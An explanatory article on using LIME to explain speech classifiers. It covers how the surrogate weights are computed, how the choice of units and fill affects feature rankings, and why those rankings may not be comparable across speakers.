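# Using LIME to explain speech classifiers: are feature rankings stable across speakers, and what do they show?

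## What LIME computes for a speech classifier

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates which parts of an input contributed to a machine-learning classifier's output. It treats the classifier as a black box, so it only needs to feed in inputs and read the scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method with examples from text and images. Researchers have since applied it to speech classifiers that detect emotions, screen for illnesses such as depression, or recognise spoken commands.

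For one recording, LIME produces a list of numbers, one for each part of the recording. Researchers often combine the lists from many recordings into a ranking of features. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026), for example, ranks the features used by its best depression classifier by LIME importance. Whether such a ranking is stable across speakers, and what it shows, depends first on what the numbers measure.

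### The inputs of a speech classifier

A speech classifier takes a recording and returns a score, usually a probability, for each of several classes, such as "angry" and "sad". Developers train it on labelled recordings. They can give it the sound in quite different forms.

The rawest representation of speech is the waveform, the sequence of sound-pressure values recorded by a microphone. Pretrained speech networks such as wav2vec 2.0 take 16,000 of these values per second, so a few seconds of speech contain tens of thousands of them, as Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. A spectrogram represents the same signal as a grid showing the energy at each time and frequency.

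Acoustic descriptors are predefined measurements of a recording, such as mean pitch or jitter, the small irregularity between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next. Cepstral coefficients, which *Dyship* (2026) describes as a compact representation of the spectral envelope, are also acoustic descriptors. One common set, eGeMAPS, has 88 descriptors, and its designers picked them because earlier sets had grown so large, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026).

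A learned embedding is the list of numbers that a pretrained network computes for a stretch of sound. The three networks in *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets* (2026) produce 768 or 1,024 numbers every 20 milliseconds, and an individual number need not correspond to anything physical. Hand-picked descriptors are still used. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) compares classifiers that run on embeddings with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that runs on acoustic descriptors.

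### From one recording to a list of weights

LIME first splits the recording into units that a person can understand, whatever input the classifier itself takes, because a weight for a single coordinate of an embedding would not help a reader. Each unit receives a weight, and it can be a word, a time segment, a frequency band or an acoustic descriptor. Versions of LIME for audio mostly keep the general algorithm and change the units, according to *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021). In *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*, Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025) cut each recording into eight equal frequency bands between 0 and 8 kHz. They used the same bands for a classifier that runs on acoustic descriptors and one that runs on wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, which let them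 compare the two.

LIME then makes altered copies of the recording. For each copy it draws a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per unit. A one keeps the unit, and a zero replaces it with a fill, such as silence or noise. In the image version of the software, each entry is equally likely to be one or zero. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, used segments of 100 milliseconds and masked them in runs of one, three or five until 20, 30 or 40 percent of the recording was masked. An acoustic descriptor is a number rather than a stretch of sound, so LIME replaces it with another value, which it may draw at random from a suitable distribution.

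Next, LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for one class. A thousand copies require a thousand runs, which take up nearly all the computing time. A classifier with four emotions needs a separate explanation for each, because the same frequency band can raise the score for "angry" and lower it for "sad".

A copy with most of its units missing is a poor guide to how the classifier handles the original, so LIME gives each copy a closeness value that falls as the copy departs from the original. Finally it fits a linear model, the surrogate, that predicts the classifier's scores from the masks alone. The fit minimises a locally weighted squared loss:

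$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,\bigl(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad g(z)=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j z_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of altered copies and $d$ is the number of units. Copy $i$ has mask $z_i$, which produces the altered recording $x_i$. The classifier's score for that recording is $f(x_i)$, and the surrogate's prediction of that score is $g(z_i)$. In the formula for $g$, the entry $z_j$ is 1 if the mask keeps unit $j$ and 0 otherwise, $w_0$ is the intercept, and $w_j$ is the weight of unit $j$. The closeness of copy $i$ to the original is $\pi_i=\exp(-D_i^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D_i$ is the distance between them and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast closeness falls with distance.

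With many units, minimizing the loss alone can produce a long, unstable list of weights, so LIME adds a penalty. To get a short list, Ribeiro and colleagues selected a fixed number $K$ of units with the lasso, a regression that drives small weights to exactly zero, and then fitted ordinary least squares to those units. The software defaults to ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, shrinking every weight somewhat but removing none.

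The weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ are the explanation. A weight's sign shows whether the unit raises or lowers the score, and its size shows how strongly.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) places LIME among 26 methods that explain a model by removing features and observing how its behaviour changes. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they record, and how they summarise the results. For a speech classifier, LIME replaces the removed features with a fill, records the class score, and summarises the results with a weighted linear fit. Changing any of these choices can change the weights, even when the classifier stays the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices, and that researchers should report the choices along with the result.

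### Three words, worked by hand

Take an utterance of three words, with the words as units. Suppose the classifier's score for some class follows the rule

$$f(z)=0.1+0.6\,z_2+0.2\,z_1z_3$$

Word 2 adds 0.6 whenever it is present. Words 1 and 3 add 0.2, but only when both are present. Three units allow only eight masks, so we use all of them instead of sampling. We weight them equally and leave out the penalty.

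| Words kept | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived a formula that gives the weights directly in this equal-count case. A unit's weight is twice the difference between the average score over the masks that keep it and the average over all masks. The eight scores average 0.45. The four scores with word 2 average 0.75, so its weight is 2 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.6. The four with word 1 average 0.5, as do the four with word 3, so each of those words has a weight of 0.1. Each word is present in half the masks, so the intercept is 0.45 minus half the sum of the weights, or 0.05.

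For the full utterance the surrogate predicts 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.85, while the true score is 0.9. The surrogate is off by 0.05 in every row of the table, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and it accounts for about 97 percent of the variance in the scores. An analyst would see little wrong with this fit, but the weights don't show that words 1 and 3 matter only together. A classifier with the purely additive rule $0.05+0.1z_1+0.6z_2+0.1z_3$ would receive exactly the same explanation. Under that rule, deleting word 1 always lowers the score by 0.1. Under the real rule, deleting it lowers the score by 0.2 if word 3 is present and by nothing if word 3 is already gone, and the weight of 0.1 is the average of these two effects.

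Weighting copies by their closeness to the full utterance changes the word weights but still doesn't show the joint effect. With the default kernel of the image software, the full utterance counts 1, a copy with one word missing counts 0.76 and a copy with two missing counts 0.24, and the weights of words 1 and 3 rise to about 0.15. SHAP, a related method that takes its weights from cooperative game theory, forces the surrogate to match the classifier on the original input. In this example, it gives the same three word weights as the equal-count fit, with an intercept of 0.1, so it predicts exactly 0.9 for the full utterance, but it doesn't show the joint effect either.

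Leaving out one word at a time is a simpler procedure than LIME. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) silenced each word in turn and recorded the drop in probability. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location class by 0.997, and silencing "heat" lowered it by 0.323. These drops sum to more than 1, and a probability cannot fall by that much, so the two effects cannot simply add up. The words interact in the classifier, and a linear surrogate has no term for that interaction.

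The shrinkage increases with the number of units a cue requires. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that when a detector responds only if $p$ units are all present, each unit receives about $1/2^{p-1}$ of the full effect. If a spoken phrase is worth 0.8 but needs all five of its words, each word would get a weight of about 0.05 and rank below a single word worth 0.1.

How much this matters in real audio seems to depend on the task. Bolaños and colleagues compared linear surrogates with a random forest, which can represent interactions, on five tasks where they knew the position of the target sound. The random forest did best, which they took as a sign that linear models miss interactions between segments. But in one task, spotting the word "little" in read speech, every surrogate located the word almost perfectly.

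### One recording and many

All the weights so far are local, meaning that they describe how the classifier treats one recording and altered copies of it. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that neither can replace the other, because a feature can matter for one input but hardly matter overall, or the reverse.

SP-LIME, a procedure introduced with LIME, picks a small, varied set of inputs for a person to inspect. To choose them, it scores each feature by the square root of its summed absolute weights. Speech researchers often use the mean absolute weight across recordings or speakers instead. Both measures drop the sign, so a frequency band that raises the score for "angry" in half the recordings and lowers it in the other half can rank as high as one that always raises it.

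Any such summary needs units that match across recordings. Every recording has a band from 2 to 3 kHz, but few contain the word "bedroom". Pastor and colleagues dealt with this by pooling all segments with the same transcribed word. The pooled scores showed that the spoken word "pause" counted towards the correct action, "deactivate", but also, wrongly, towards "decrease".

### Four questions about the weights

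A "stable" LIME ranking can mean several things. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) group variation from the input, the sampling, repeated runs and the underlying model under one heading, the stability issue. They add that a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell which of these caused it. An analyst can find the cause by varying one source at a time.

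Repeat-run stability is agreement between explanations of the same recording and the same classifier when LIME draws new random masks. Any disagreement comes only from sampling error. Ribeiro and colleagues expected little sampling error because the kernel discounts distant copies, and Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the explanation's weights settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. The three-word example uses every possible mask, so its repeat-run stability is perfect, but its explanation still doesn't show the joint effect.

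Retraining agreement is agreement between explanations of the same recording from classifiers trained the same way but with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Shen and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 with nine seeds for each task. Disagreement is harder to interpret here, because if the nine versions learned to use different cues, a good explanation method should report different weights. Shen and colleagues assume that the versions rely on comparable features, since all are accurate and nearly always give the same answers. Under that assumption, a difference between explanations counts against the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes retraining noise from disagreement between LIME and SHAP when they explain the same trained model.

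Speaker agreement is how closely the feature rankings obtained separately for different speakers match. Low agreement is not necessarily a fault, since a classifier may really depend on pitch for one speaker and on tempo for another. Hjuler and colleagues averaged weights over ten utterances per emotion, balanced across speakers, and kept the random seed constant so that both classifiers were tested on similar alterations. This makes the comparison between classifiers fair, but the pooled averages do not show how closely one speaker's ranking resembles another's, and the constant seed leaves unknown how much the weights would change with new masks.

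Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the classifier actually uses. None of the agreement measures can establish it, because a program that printed "pitch, loudness, speaking rate" for every recording would score perfectly on all of them without ever running the classifier. Testing faithfulness is difficult because nobody can observe a large network's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Ribeiro and colleagues were able to run an unusually direct test because they trained text classifiers that could use at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. For a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, the correct features are not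 known.

Plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, does not answer any of the four questions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The depression study relies on plausibility when it reports that its features broadly agree with earlier findings on depressed speech and concludes that the LIME selection is highly interpretable. That agreement is useful to know, but a list of features can match the clinical literature whether or not the classifier depends on them in that order.

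An explanation can look implausible and still describe the classifier correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But 99 percent of the training posts that contained "Posting" belonged to the "Atheism" class, and the researchers found this fault in the dataset because the weights looked odd.

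## Choosing what the weights refer to

LIME assigns weights only to units that the analyst has defined in advance. If those units are time segments, LIME cannot show that a classifier depends on pitch, even if it does, because pitch is not one of the units. The choice of units also determines whether weights can be compared across speakers.

### Time segments, frequency bands and blocks

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) introduced SoundLIME, an adaptation of LIME to audio. SoundLIME assigns weights to stretches of time, parts of the frequency spectrum, or rectangular blocks of a spectrogram.

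Equal time segments are the easiest to build because the analyst simply cuts the recording at regular intervals. The weights then show when the evidence occurs, which suits tasks that detect events, such as a keyword or a laugh. Mishra and colleagues examined detectors that classify whether one second of music contains singing. They cut each excerpt into ten segments of 100 milliseconds, made 1,000 altered copies and kept the three most influential segments.

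One detector was a decision tree with 71.4 percent accuracy. In an excerpt with singing only in the first 0.4 seconds, the tree gave singing a probability of 0.80, but two of its top three segments contained only instruments. In another, with singing only in the last 0.4 seconds, the probability was 0.92, and two of the top three segments again fell outside the singing. A random forest with 76.3 percent accuracy had all three of its top segments inside the singing in that second excerpt. Mishra and colleagues suspected that the tree was detecting the onsets of instrumental notes. These results are a good reason to distrust the tree, but they don't measure how often it goes wrong, because the paper shows only four excerpts, all from one song.

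Mishra and colleagues say a segment must last at least 100 milliseconds for a person to hear clearly what it contains. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used segments of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, to explain speech recognisers' transcripts. At that length a three-second recording has 94 units, and Wu and colleagues point out that such frames only make sense in groups. Time segments of any length also don't show which property of the sound mattered. If a speaker sounds angry throughout a sentence, the weights will probably be small and spread over all of it.

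Frequency bands show which part of the spectrum matters, but not when. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026), a study of language models that accept audio, removes a band by computing a spectrum for each short frame of the recording, setting every value inside the band to zero in all frames, and converting the result back into a waveform. The study removes one band at a time and fits no surrogate, but LIME can use the same bands by removing several together.

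The study spaces its bands on the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch. With the usual formula, eight mel bands between 0 and 8 kHz range from about 260 Hz wide at the bottom to about 2,350 Hz at the top. The eight equal bands that Hjuler and colleagues used are each 1,000 Hz wide, so LIME could rank the same classifier's frequencies quite differently under the two divisions.

Frequency bands suit tasks where the cue occupies a fixed frequency range. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) describes earlier work on detecting synthetic speech in which removing selected frequencies exposed biases in the models. But a band can be far wider than the cue inside it. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) reports that altering a single frequency is often enough to change an audio classifier's decision. A large weight for a band from 2 to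 3 kHz therefore doesn't show whether the classifier uses the whole band or only a narrow part of it.

Weights on time-frequency blocks show when the evidence occurs and at what frequencies. For a neural network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts, Mishra and colleagues divided the spectrogram into 24 blocks (six time segments by four frequency bands) and used 2,000 altered copies. In an excerpt with singing in the first 0.9 seconds, the three blocks with the largest positive weights all contained singing, and the blocks with negative weights all came after the first second.

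Mishra and colleagues also compared the blocks with saliency maps, which use the network's gradients to mark the input values that most affect its output. Over 1,349 excerpts, the top three blocks contained 46.5 percent of the marked points on average. Three blocks cover about an eighth of the spectrogram, so any three would contain about an eighth of the points if the points were evenly spread. But the share contained in the top three ranged from under 10 percent to 100 percent across excerpts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a linear surrogate fits badly where the network's decision boundary is strongly curved.

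Some researchers use image software to divide the spectrogram into irregular patches instead of a grid. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) tried LIME on spectrograms of bird song and found that LIME sometimes marked empty regions as important. Moving a sound upwards in a spectrogram changes its pitch, whereas moving an object upwards in a photograph doesn't change what it is. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) argues that this difference between the time and frequency axes is one reason why methods from vision need separate study in audio.

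### Separated sources, and why they give little for one speaker

Two sounds can overlap in a spectrogram and both remain audible. A single voice or instrument also produces harmonics, energy at multiples of its pitch, which appear as separate stripes rather than one patch. *audioLIME* (2020) therefore uses sound sources instead of patches as its units. A source-separation program splits a piece of music into tracks such as vocals, drums and bass, and each mask switches tracks on or off, so every altered copy still sounds like music.

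*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) tested the design on classifiers with a known fault. The networks were trained to tell guitar from piano on mixes where drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. One version scored 99.9 percent on test mixes of the same kind and 12.6 percent when drums accompanied the piano instead. In more than 99 percent of the reversed mixes that the networks labelled "guitar", drums had the largest positive weight. The result held with several separation programs and with the original separate tracks.

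Four to six sources also allow only 16 to 64 masks, so Haunschmid and colleagues could run all of them and had no sampling error. An earlier study of music emotion used image patches and needed about 300 units and 50,000 copies for each explanation. The sources have the same names in every excerpt, so explanations are easy to combine. Across 478 snippets from six songs, vocals contributed most to the tag "Hip-Hop".

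But Haunschmid and colleagues could not tell which aspect of the vocals mattered, and that is usually what analysts of speech classifiers want to know. Separating a recording of one speaker yields a voice and some background. Removing the voice leaves almost nothing to classify, so the voice will nearly always get a large weight, and the analyst learns nothing about pitch, tempo or wording.

Separation is more useful for speech when the recording contains sound that should not affect the classification. A large weight on the background would suggest that the classifier is using cues from the room or the microphone. In an interview, the interviewer's voice could be a separate unit. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* cites evidence that models trained on its interview data can exploit the interviewer's behaviour. It checked for this by comparing the errors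 of systems that used the patient's speech with those of systems that used the interviewer's, and did not use separation units.

In *CoughLIME*, Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller (2022) made the single-source objection about coughs and compared five ways of dividing a recording into units for a classifier that detects COVID-19. The method they introduced uses a loudness threshold of 75 decibels to find the quiet points between coughs, so that each unit holds a whole cough. Another, non-negative matrix factorisation, describes the spectrogram as a sum of a few spectral shapes, each with its own rise and fall over time.

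To score the methods, the researchers silenced the units with the most weight and recorded how often the classifier kept its original answer, then did the same with randomly chosen units. The score is the area between the two curves, as a percentage of the graph's total area. Loudness units scored 19.5 percent, time segments 13.3, frequency bands 9.4, combined loudness and frequency units 5.7, and matrix factorisation 4.1.

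This supports cutting a recording where the sound naturally divides, at least for coughs. It is weaker evidence that loudness units give more accurate weights, because a unit containing a whole cough removes more of the relevant sound than a narrow band does. Loudness units are also hard to rank across people, because their number changes from file to file and one person's third cough doesn't correspond to any particular cough from another person.

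### Words, phonemes and manner of speaking

For speech with linguistic content, words are the obvious units for the weights to refer to. Forced alignment, which matches a transcript to a recording, gives each word's start and end times. Pastor and colleagues (2024) used WhisperX to transcribe the recordings and align the words. They silenced words instead of cutting them out, because shortening the recording could itself affect the classifier. They applied both the leave-one-out procedure and LIME to these words.

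Words suit tasks where the classifier should respond to what people say, such as recognising commands. When the researchers kept only the words that LIME ranked highest, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.17 on English and Italian commands and by 0.26 on emotional speech. When they ranked the words at random instead, it fell by 0.34 to 0.56 on commands and by 0.45 on emotional speech. The top words therefore held much of the evidence for emotion, but less than for commands, as one would expect if the voice also conveys emotion. This comparison is only suggestive, because the classifiers and recordings also differed between the tasks.

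Alignment depends on the transcript. WhisperX had a word error rate of 1.7 percent on the English commands but 15.8 percent on the emotional speech. Some of these errors only mislabel a correctly located stretch of sound, but a missed or invented word changes the units that receive weights.

The method also leaves out pauses, on the assumption that they carry no meaning and do not affect the classification. That seems reasonable for commands such as "turn up the heat" but quite risky for health tasks. The depression study kept silences when computing its eGeMAPS descriptors, because silence often accompanies signs of depression. An analyst who uses words as units for such a task should probably treat pauses as units too.

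Pastor and colleagues also proposed a separate test of the manner of speaking. They altered a whole recording by shifting its pitch, changing its speed, or adding noise or reverberation. They repeated each change at several strengths and averaged the fall in probability. On the English commands, noise lowered the probability of the predicted action by 0.37 on average and reverberation by 0.27, while changes in pitch and speed lowered it by 0.07 to 0.13. For the one command they examined closely, pitch affected the prediction only when shifted by three semitones or more.

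These averages are not LIME weights, since no surrogate is involved, and they don't belong in the same ranking as the words. They also measure something slightly different, because a classifier that fails in noise was not necessarily using the absence of noise as a cue. The noise may have made the words unintelligible. The pitch result is easier to interpret, although the researchers note that the effect of a shift depends on the speaker's original pitch.

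Phonemes, the individual sounds that distinguish one word from another, are finer units that suit questions about pronunciation or about which sounds a recogniser confuses. They take more work to use, and *Listening with Attention* (2026) points out that a study applying LIME to phoneme recognition needed manual segmentation.

In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) argue against starting with words or phonemes. They argue that speech models process short frames, and that imposing human-defined units beforehand can hide what the model does. They recommend computing scores for the smallest units available, then adding them up to get scores for words.

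Scoring small units and adding up their weights is good advice for methods that score every input value in one pass, but it can fail with LIME. If a classifier needs all eight frames of a short word, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for cues that need several units together gives each frame 1/128 of the full effect. The eight weights then add up to about 6 percent of that effect, while a single unit covering the word would receive all of it. Real classifiers tolerate some missing frames, so the loss will usually be smaller, but an analyst using LIME can't assume that the weights of small units will add up to the full effect.

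### Tables of acoustic descriptors

Some classifiers receive a table instead of sound, with one row per recording or speaker and one column per acoustic descriptor. LIME can then treat each descriptor as a unit, and the weights indicate which measurable properties of the voice mattered, which is what clinicians tend to ask. The depression study averaged each descriptor over a speaker's turns longer than four seconds, which gave one row per speaker. LIME ranked the delay before answering a question first for the study's best classifier.

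This approach works directly only if the classifier takes the table as its input. Because wav2vec 2.0 takes audio, the analyst would have to change the jitter in the recording, which usually changes other acoustic features too.

Even a named feature can be hard to interpret. Nine of the 15 descriptors in the depression ranking are cepstral, and the second-ranked descriptor is the average acceleration of the sixth cepstral coefficient. Mishra and colleagues explain that low coefficients roughly describe the broad shape of the spectrum and high ones its fine detail, but that combinations of coefficients are hard to relate to anything audible.

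There is a less visible complication in the software. The documentation for LIME shows that, unless the analyst changes a setting, it divides every continuous column into four ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the procedure:

1. LIME places the boundaries so that each range holds a quarter of the values in a reference dataset, normally the training data.
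2. For each altered copy and each descriptor, it picks one of the four ranges at random and draws a value from within that range.
3. The mask has a one if the copy falls in the same range as the speaker and a zero otherwise.

A weight therefore belongs to a condition such as "pitch range above 9 semitones", and not to pitch range as such. If LIME makes many copies and counts them all equally, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the weight of descriptor $j$ approaches

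$$w_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid b_j=b_j^{*}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is the number of ranges, $b_j$ is the range that the copy falls in and $b_j^{*}$ is the speaker's own range. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the copies. With a little algebra, this is the average score when the descriptor is in the speaker's own range minus the average score when it is in any of the others.

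Take a made-up depression classifier whose score falls steadily as pitch range grows:

| Speaker's pitch range | Average score for copies in this range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 semitones | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 4 to 6 semitones | 0.60 | +0.07 |
| 6 to 9 semitones | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| above 9 semitones | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The classifier applies one rule to everybody, but speakers at the extremes get weights three times as large as speakers in the middle. If the same classifier also adds 0.15 to the score whenever jitter is above the median, jitter has a weight of +0.10 or −0.10 for every speaker. Pitch range then ranks above jitter for half the speakers and below it for the other half. An analyst who compared these rankings might well conclude, wrongly, that the classifier uses different cues for different people.

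Garreau and von Luxburg also show that an explanation depends only on which ranges the speaker's values fall in. If two speakers match on everything else, pitch ranges of 9.1 and 20 semitones produce the same weights, while 8.9 and 9.1 produce different ones. The weights also depend on the number of ranges. If the made-up classifier's average scores fell in equal steps over five ranges, a speaker in the middle one would get a weight of exactly zero for pitch range.

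The boundaries come from the data the analyst supplies. If the data include both men and women, most women will probably fall in the upper ranges for mean pitch and most men in the lower ones. A weight for "mean pitch above 190 Hz" then partly reflects how the classifier treats women, and it may have little to do with how the classifier treats an unusually high voice.

The analyst can turn the ranges off. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that dividing values into ranges breaks the obvious link between LIME's weights and the slope of the classifier's function. Without ranges, according to work cited by Garreau and von Luxburg, LIME comes close to methods based on that slope. This setting looks better for comparing speakers when effects are roughly linear, since LIME would then give every speaker about the same weight for pitch range in the made-up classifier. Ranges work better when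 both very low and very high values raise the score, because a single slope could be near zero. A ranking that lists "pitch range" is incomplete without the setting that produced it. The depression study's ranking gives descriptor names with no ranges attached.

Some tables have several values per descriptor. *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), which used SHAP, places the values from every frame side by side in one long row. "Feature 1191" in its ranking is a cepstral coefficient at one moment, so the column behaves like a time segment even though it looks like a descriptor.

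### What lines up between speakers

If two people say different sentences, the fourth word of one doesn't correspond to the fourth word of the other, and the same is true of their fourth time segments. Averaging LIME weights by position would therefore produce numbers with no clear meaning.

Having everyone read the same sentence solves the problem for words but not for time segments. If one person takes 2.0 seconds and another 2.6, the segment from 0.9 to 1.0 seconds is nearly halfway through the first speaker's sentence but little more than a third of the way through the second's. In free speech, pooling identical words, as Pastor and colleagues did, helps only with words that most speakers use, mainly ones like "the" and "and". Phonemes are more promising if the alignment is accurate, since a few minutes of English will contain nearly all of them.

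Frequency bands and descriptors are defined the same way for every speaker, but a band does not contain the same thing in every voice. Fucci and colleagues stress that pitch is specific to the speaker and that different speech sounds have different characteristic frequencies. A voice with a pitch of 110 Hz has nine harmonics below 1 kHz, while one at 220 Hz has four.

Formants, the vocal tract resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, also vary between speakers, and are higher in a shorter vocal tract. If a formant is at 1,900 Hz in one voice and 15 percent higher in another, it is at 2,185 Hz in the second voice, in the next 1 kHz band. LIME would then rank different bands first for the two speakers even if the classifier relied on the same formant for both. Two speakers can also share a top band when the classifier relied on a different formant for each.

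Descriptors avoid this problem because a measurement of the second formant follows the formant wherever it lies. They are the most comparable units for speakers who say different things, as long as the analyst accounts for the ranges. Bands are the usual fallback for a classifier that takes raw sound. When using bands, it makes sense to check pitch and formants before interpreting a difference in ranking as a difference in cues.

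| Unit | Question it can answer | Suitable tasks | Comparable across speakers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time segments | When does the evidence occur? | Keywords, laughs, coughs and other events | No, even for the same sentence, unless the timing also matches |
| Phonemes | Which speech sounds matter? | Pronunciation, speech recognition | Yes, if pooled by phoneme and accurately aligned |
| Words | Which spoken words matter? | Commands, topics, sentiment in wording | Only for shared words |
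| Frequency bands | Which part of the spectrum matters? | Synthetic speech, recording faults, emotion | In name, but harmonics and formants shift between voices |
| Time-frequency blocks | Where in the spectrogram is the evidence? | Short events with a distinctive spectrum | No, for the same reasons as time segments and bands |
| Separated sources | Which voice or sound matters? | Music, conversations, checks for background noise | Yes, but with little to learn from a single speaker |
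| Acoustic descriptors | Which measurable property matters? | Illness and emotion, with classifiers that take descriptors | Yes, if the analyst accounts for value ranges and the reference data |

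## How the way audio is altered affects the weights

A classifier needs a complete input, so LIME replaces a word or frequency band with other audio instead of removing it. The classifier responds to this replacement as well as to the sound that remains. If each word or band affects the classifier's output independently, its weight is the effect of the original audio minus the effect of the replacement, so changing the replacement can change the weight.

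### Why silence is not empty

Silence, an obvious replacement for removed words, is itself evidence in some tasks. *The order in speech disorder* (2025), a review of clinical speech classifiers, lists the number and length of pauses among the useful cues for cognitive impairment. *Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) compares 88 recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease to 88 of healthy people, and pauses tend to be longer in the Alzheimer's recordings.

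Suppose a word lasts 0.4 seconds and has a 0.3-second pause on each side. Silencing the word creates a single 1.0-second pause. If the classifier treats long pauses as a sign of Alzheimer's disease, its score rises, and LIME gives the word a negative weight, as if the word were evidence of good health. Any other word of that length in that position would get much the same weight.

Digital silence also differs from a real pause, which contains room noise that can reveal the diagnosis. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) showed this for a widely used set of Alzheimer's recordings, where silent segments alone were enough to separate patients from healthy speakers.

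*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) looked for the same fault in five other speech collections. For dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control, a classifier using wav2vec 2.0 embeddings had a weighted F1 score of 0.90 on the non-speech parts and 0.87 on full recordings. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) That collection has only 15 speakers, so the test set contained about three people. In a smartphone collection for Parkinson's disease, the score was only 0.46 on the non-speech parts, compared with 0.74 on full recordings. The fault is probably common, but an analyst has to check for it in each dataset.

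Filling a word with zeros also deletes the room noise under it. If the classifier relies on that noise, the word can get a large weight for that reason alone. Filling the word with noise copied from the recording's pauses would keep room noise in every altered copy. The weights would then reflect the speech more accurately, but they would no longer show that the classifier relies on room noise.

Silencing one unit can also change the others, because some systems rescale each recording to a fixed average power before classifying it. If the silenced words held half of the recording's energy, rescaling raises everything else by about 3 decibels. This matters if the classifier uses loudness, and Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness descriptors were the most important in their dysarthria data.

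### Three fills in three sound classifiers

In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues tested whether any fill is neutral. They used three classifiers trained on AudioSet, a large collection of sound clips with 527 classes. One is a transformer called AST, and the other two are versions of a network called PANNs. The only difference between the two PANNs versions is that one was trained with SpecAugment, which blanks out random parts of the spectrogram. AST was also trained with SpecAugment.

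The researchers used 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes, which included speech and whispering as well as sounds such as dogs, rain and drum kits. The zero fill was silence. The mean fill held each frequency at its average level over the clip, which turns a changing sound into a steady one. The noise fill gave each frequency random levels, scaled to the same average.

They began by replacing the entire clip. The table gives the leading class for each fill and the classifier's average confidence in it.

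| Classifier | Zero | Mean | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, with SpecAugment | Silence, 0.608 | Mains hum, 0.691 | White noise, 0.466 |
| PANNs, without SpecAugment | Silence, 0.327 | Buzzer, 0.216 | White noise, 0.342 |
| PANNs, with SpecAugment | Music, 0.187 | Sine wave, 0.512 | Static, 0.229 |

The zero fill removes the whole clip, so each classifier's top class was the same for all 1,100 clips. The other two fills keep the clip's average spectrum, and the top class varied. AST ranked mains hum first for 857 clips, but the PANNs version without SpecAugment ranked buzzer, its most common top class, first for only 273. For whispering clips under the mean fill, the most common top class was mains hum for AST and sine wave for the PANNs version with SpecAugment.

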